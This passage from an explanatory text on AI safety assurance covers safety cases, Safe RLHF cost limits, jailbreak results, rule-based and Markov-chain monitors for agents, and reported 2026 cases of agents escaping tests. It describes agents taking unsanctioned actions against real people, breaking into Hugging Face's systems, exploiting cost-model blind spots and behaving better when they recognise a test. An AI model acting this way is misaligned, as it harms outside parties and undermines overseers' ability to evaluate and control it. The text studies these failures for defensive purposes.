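A regulator has to decide whether the risk of a particular use is acceptable, and performance reports do not establish this. Assurance methods therefore rely on a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

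The InnoCube trial can serve as an example, although Djebko and colleagues do not present it in this form. They did analyse in advance how the satellite could fail, and they took the idea of the Safety Cage from a European handbook on machine learning in space. Their precautions fit into a short argument:

1. The claim is that the experiment will not endanger the satellite by making it spin too fast.
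2. The caps on the wheels limit how fast the policy can make it spin. The evidence is the mass and shape of the wheels and the satellite.
3. If it spins too fast anyway, the monitor switches the controller off. The evidence would be tests of the monitor with artificial faults.
4. With the controller off, the satellite can tumble safely. The evidence is its power budget.

The safety argument also has to cover the switch-off itself, because stopping wheels that have built up momentum can set the satellite spinning. But no step in the argument depends on how good the learned policy is. The policy's quality mattered much less for the satellite's survival than for the experiment's success. Making a safety case this way takes little work, but it is possible only when the layers around the policy are sufficient by themselves. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state, so the case for a learned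 autopilot would need either a trusted fallback or strong evidence about the policy itself.

A safety case applies only within a stated operating domain, the set of conditions its evidence covers. For InnoCube, these might include the length of the experiment and the satellite's rotation at the start. The final policy trained with starting rotations of up to 5 degrees per second on each axis. In a flight on 13 December 2025, the satellite was turning at 6.2 degrees per second on one axis when the policy took over. The policy still settled in 58 seconds, but software enforcing a strict operating domain would have checked the rotation first and not handed over control.

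Monitoring in use shows whether the system stays within its domain and whether the assumptions in the argument remain true. It can start before the policy controls anything. *LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for liquid cooling in data centres, includes a plan for doing this. Developers would first build safety limits in simulation, then test on a small physical system. Next, the policy would run in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, receiving live data and recording what it would have done while the old controller stays in charge. Finally, it would control a few non-critical units under supervision.

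Shadow mode carries almost no risk and can expose absurd commands or missing sensor data. It cannot show the consequences of the policy's commands, because they are not carried out. If the policy would have let a room warm up slowly over three hours, the old controller still keeps the room cool, so the policy is never tested in the warm room it would have created. Evidence of those consequences has to come from the limited trial in the last stage, where the server-room project began.

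Several standards build on these ideas. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but lets the manufacturer choose the technology. ISO/IEC TS 22440 applies functional safety, the long-established discipline of making safety-related control systems fail rarely and predictably, to AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that requires developers to define an operating domain. The guidance covered only models that stop learning before approval, so it would not apply to a controller that retrains every day, as BCOOLER did.

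AMLAS gives more detailed instructions for the learned component itself. Its six stages are defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a matching part of the argument. If verification shows that the component fails a requirement under some conditions, the developers may have to return to the data, the training or even the requirement.

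In most machine learning, developers can collect the data and check that they cover the operating domain before training starts. Reinforcement learning does not fit this sequence neatly, because the policy generates its own data by acting, and the reward influences which situations it encounters. A delivery robot that loses a lot of reward for every collision may learn early in training to avoid narrow aisles, and so gather almost no experience of them. Developers therefore have to assess the reward when they assess the data.

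*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. It acknowledges this overlap between the data and training stages but leaves it to future work. It illustrates the adapted method, AMLAS-RL, with a vehicle that learns to drive to a goal as part of a delivery system. The method's developers plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot trained in simulation. They will then need simulator evidence that remains valid for the physical robot, which the published example does not address.

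## Language-model agents

Unlike the controllers in the earlier sections, which output a fan speed, a set of forces or advice from a short list, a large language model outputs text. The model becomes an agent when other software passes that text to tools, such as a payment system or a program that runs code. Researchers have applied constrained MDPs, shields and run-time monitors to language models and these agents. These methods need some combination of states, actions and costs, none of which has an obvious definition for a language model.

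### A cost limit for a chatbot

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned this procedure into a constrained MDP:

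1. Annotators label a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that its output is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.
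3. The chatbot learns to maximise the average predicted reward, while a Lagrangian penalty holds the average predicted cost to a limit.

The prompt serves as the state and the whole response as the action, so an episode has only one step.

Dai and colleagues gave Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot of the time, three rounds of this training. After the first round, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training set. The share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.5% on the evaluation prompts. Human evaluators also found the final chatbot more helpful than the original, so it had not become safe merely by refusing to answer. But the evaluation prompts included a tenth of those found in each search, so they partly resembled the training prompts.

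### Why meeting the limit does not limit harm

Dai and colleagues originally wanted the predicted cost of every response to be at most 0, but they considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead. On the icy grid, a limit on average cost also limits the probability of harm, because no step has a negative cost. But in Safe RLHF, very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 90 responses have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of 0 even though a tenth of the responses are harmful. A stricter limit reduces this problem but does not remove it.

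The cost is also only a prediction. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) states the underlying assumption that a true but unknown cost function exists and that people's comparisons reflect it with some randomness. Dai and colleagues' final cost model agreed with the annotators' safety labels on 86% of test responses, but the annotators agreed with each other about safety only 67% of the time.

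A cost model can be much less accurate on the responses that training produces than on its test data. Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions, and the chatbot has three possible responses:

| Response | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| refusal | 0.2 | −1 | no |
| plain instructions | 1.0 | +1 | yes |
| instructions told as a story | 0.9 | −1 | yes |

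If stories make up 1% of the test data and the cost model misjudges only those, its accuracy is 99%. But the best policy within a cost limit of −1 always tells a harmful story, because the model predicts that the story's cost is −1. In Safety Gym, by contrast, the cost signal records every time a robot enters a hazard zone.

With only a single step, errors in the transition probabilities cannot build up. The only difference left in the simulation lemma is between the starting states, which here are the prompts in training and in use. If the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions is 0.05, the rate of harmful responses can differ by at most 5 percentage points. But users choose the prompts, and a user determined to get a harmful response can make the distance 1.

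### New prompts and new cost models

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tried 120 unseen jailbreaks on a chatbot trained with Safe RLHF and classified 98 of its responses as unsafe, compared with 14 for their own chatbot. This comparison favours their chatbot, because it was trained against the same cost model that scored the responses. Its advantage was much smaller when people compared the two chatbots on 1,172 prompts. They judged the new one's response less harmful in 677 cases and the older one's in 455. The 98 failures are not directly comparable with the 2.5% rate in the original study, since the prompts, the judge and the definition of harm all differ, but they suggest that the low rate depended heavily on the choice of prompts.

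Pandit and colleagues also had both cost models score the same 1,000 responses from the older chatbot. Their own model rated 786 as safe, while the Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 as safe. Human experts confirmed that at least 714 of the responses were safe, so most of those that the Safe RLHF model rated as unsafe were safe. About 9% of the responses that each model rated as safe were unsafe, so a low predicted cost from either model did not prove that a response was harmless.

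Pandit and colleagues blame the false alarms partly on the rankings. When annotators compare two harmless responses, they still have to rank one as more harmful, which raises its predicted cost. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a harmless response's predicted cost above 0. They therefore train their cost model on labels alone. They also prove that a large enough fixed penalty keeps the average cost close to the limit, but that cost is still the model's prediction.

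Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test like the one in high-confidence policy improvement. They generate responses to prompts held out of training, and accept the chatbot only if an upper confidence bound on its average predicted cost is within the limit. They don't need importance weighting, because they can test the chatbot's own responses without showing them to users. The test guards against a lucky sample, but not against errors in the cost model or a change in the prompts.

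Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on rankings alone. Rankings determine only the differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the rankings equally well. A limit of 0 therefore no longer marks the border between harmless and harmful, and developers need another way to decide what the limit means.

Later work has mostly changed how the chatbot meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the chatbot generates a response, without changing its parameters. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm on a language model with 70 million parameters, using the cost model that Dai and colleagues published. Any blind spots in that cost model carry over to the new experiment.

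### Written rules for agents with tools

An agent that uses tools takes many steps, and its actions have effects outside the conversation. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) controls such agents with written rules, each of which specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, one rule makes the agent wait for the user's approval before any bank transfer to someone who is not a family member. Other rules stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or prompt the language model to reconsider. These rules act as a shield that uses a handwritten list of dangerous situations instead of one computed from an MDP.

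Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in simulated household tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%.

In a second test, a programming agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code in 422 cases. Wang and colleagues found that in 58 of these, the code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%. On inspection, 58 of the flagged programs were harmless.

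These results show that rules can block known risks, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the risk descriptions in the same datasets. They also had OpenAI's o1, then a leading language model, write rules from a tenth of the cases and tested those rules on the rest. This second test is a better guide to how rules handle unfamiliar situations, at least those of the same general kind. o1's rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards.

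### A small probabilistic model of the agent

Some dangers build up from steps that are harmless individually, such as turning on a stove and then going to the front door for a package. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, try to predict these dangers with a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions. Their method has four steps:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination is a state.
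2. The developers run the agent repeatedly and count how often each state follows each other state. In one example, the stove was on next in 31 of 184 cases in which it had been off with the agent in the kitchen, which gives a probability of 17%.
3. A program uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of staying safe from each state.
4. At each decision, a monitor looks up the current state. If the chance of staying safe is below a threshold, it stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

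The *ProbGuard* researchers tested the monitor on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stops the agent below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stops the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warns the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor prevented nearly all the unsafe runs, reducing them by 38 percentage points, but it also reduced completed tasks by 49 percentage points. Warnings preserved far more useful work, but the agent could ignore them.

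The researchers also tested the monitor on driving software that does not use a language model. At a 30% threshold, it raised no false alarms, but in three of seven dangerous scenarios it warned less than a second before the violation. At a 70% threshold, the longest warning time was 39 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

### What the Markov chain leaves out

Each chain came from only 30 runs. *ProbGuard* calculates that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to formally guarantee that the predicted probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. Suppose the agent has left the stove on 30 times and always returned in time. The method adds one imaginary case to every possible transition, so with two possible next states it estimates a 1 in 32 chance of danger, or about 3%. With 30 clean cases, the true chance could be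 as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

More runs would not add facts that the expert left out. If the chain records only whether the stove is on, a pot of water and a pan of hot oil count as the same state. Like any Markov model, the chain also does not account for an instruction from ten steps earlier unless one of the chosen facts reflects it. The researchers acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover these errors.

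Unlike a shield computed from an MDP, the chain describes the agent and its surroundings together, so it may become inaccurate when developers change the agent. A new language model, a different prompt or an extra tool can change the transition probabilities. The monitor's warnings can also change them, and the chain doesn't account for this because the developers recorded the original runs without warnings.

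### The edge of the test environment

In the summer of 2026, agents in several tests reached real people and systems outside the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a fictional cybersecurity exercise 122 times with agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, some directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. Euro.cz's *AI agenti si vytvořili falešné identity* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the results do not indicate how often this would happen with commercial products. AISI also admitted that it had not monitored the runs in real time.

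*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed further cases on the same day. In one, a configuration error by an outside testing company had connected OpenAI's agents to the internet. Anthropic had disclosed a similar error the week before. In an earlier OpenAI test, agents had left an environment where they were not permitted internet access and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

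In *Frozen Lake*, the agent has four moves, and none of them leads out of the grid. For an agent with internet access, the environment is everything it can reach, including systems its designers left out of the exercise. If the exercise scores only what happens inside it, the score omits any harm the agent causes outside.

An agent might also mistake real people for part of the exercise. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI's dangers, doubts this explanation for the most serious AISI case. In comments quoted by Daily Sabah, he pointed to the agent's "apparent awareness that it was targeting a real person". This is an outsider's interpretation, but if he is right, telling the agent more clearly where the exercise ends would not be enough.

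### Narrow tools and open-ended ones

The older methods carry over best when designers control which actions the agent can take. Suppose a shop's agent can look up an order, issue a refund of up to 50 dollars or pass the customer to a human. Ordinary code adds up the refunds and blocks any that would take the day's total above 1,000 dollars. The code has to track only the running total, which it can update exactly. If the code works and the agent has no other way to pay, refunds cannot exceed 1,000 dollars a day, even if someone jailbreaks the model. A safety case for this limit would not need to show that the language model behaves well.

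Reversible steps help too. Staff can cancel a mistaken refund if the shop holds every refund for an hour, and a user can restore files if the agent moves them to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. Many software agents can also stop safely at any time, although one that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

But the refund agent also writes to customers, and the limit on refunds does not cover these messages. A message might reveal another customer's address or give dangerous advice. To predict such harm, a model would need to represent who will read the message, what they already know and what they might do next. Researchers have not agreed on a set of states for representing this information.

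General-purpose tools also make a list of actions much less useful. *AgentSpec*, by Wang and colleagues, lists at least 17 actions for its household robot, such as "pick" and "pour", but only one for its programming agent, which is to run a Python program, so a rule for that agent has to evaluate the program itself. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever delete a file. A checker can block every program it cannot prove safe, but it will also block useful ones. Developers can instead run the program in a closed environment, but then safety depends on that environment keeping the program contained.

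Tests are also less informative if a language model can recognise them. A language model receives text that may contain signs of a test, whereas a policy on the icy grid receives only its current tile, which is the same in a test as in use. Suppose an agent does harm in 10% of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test, which it does 99% of the time. There is then a 74% chance that 300 test runs would contain no harm, in which case the formula for clean records would give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Running 3,000 tests would probably reveal about three failures, but the estimated failure rate would be only 0.1%, a hundredth of the true rate.
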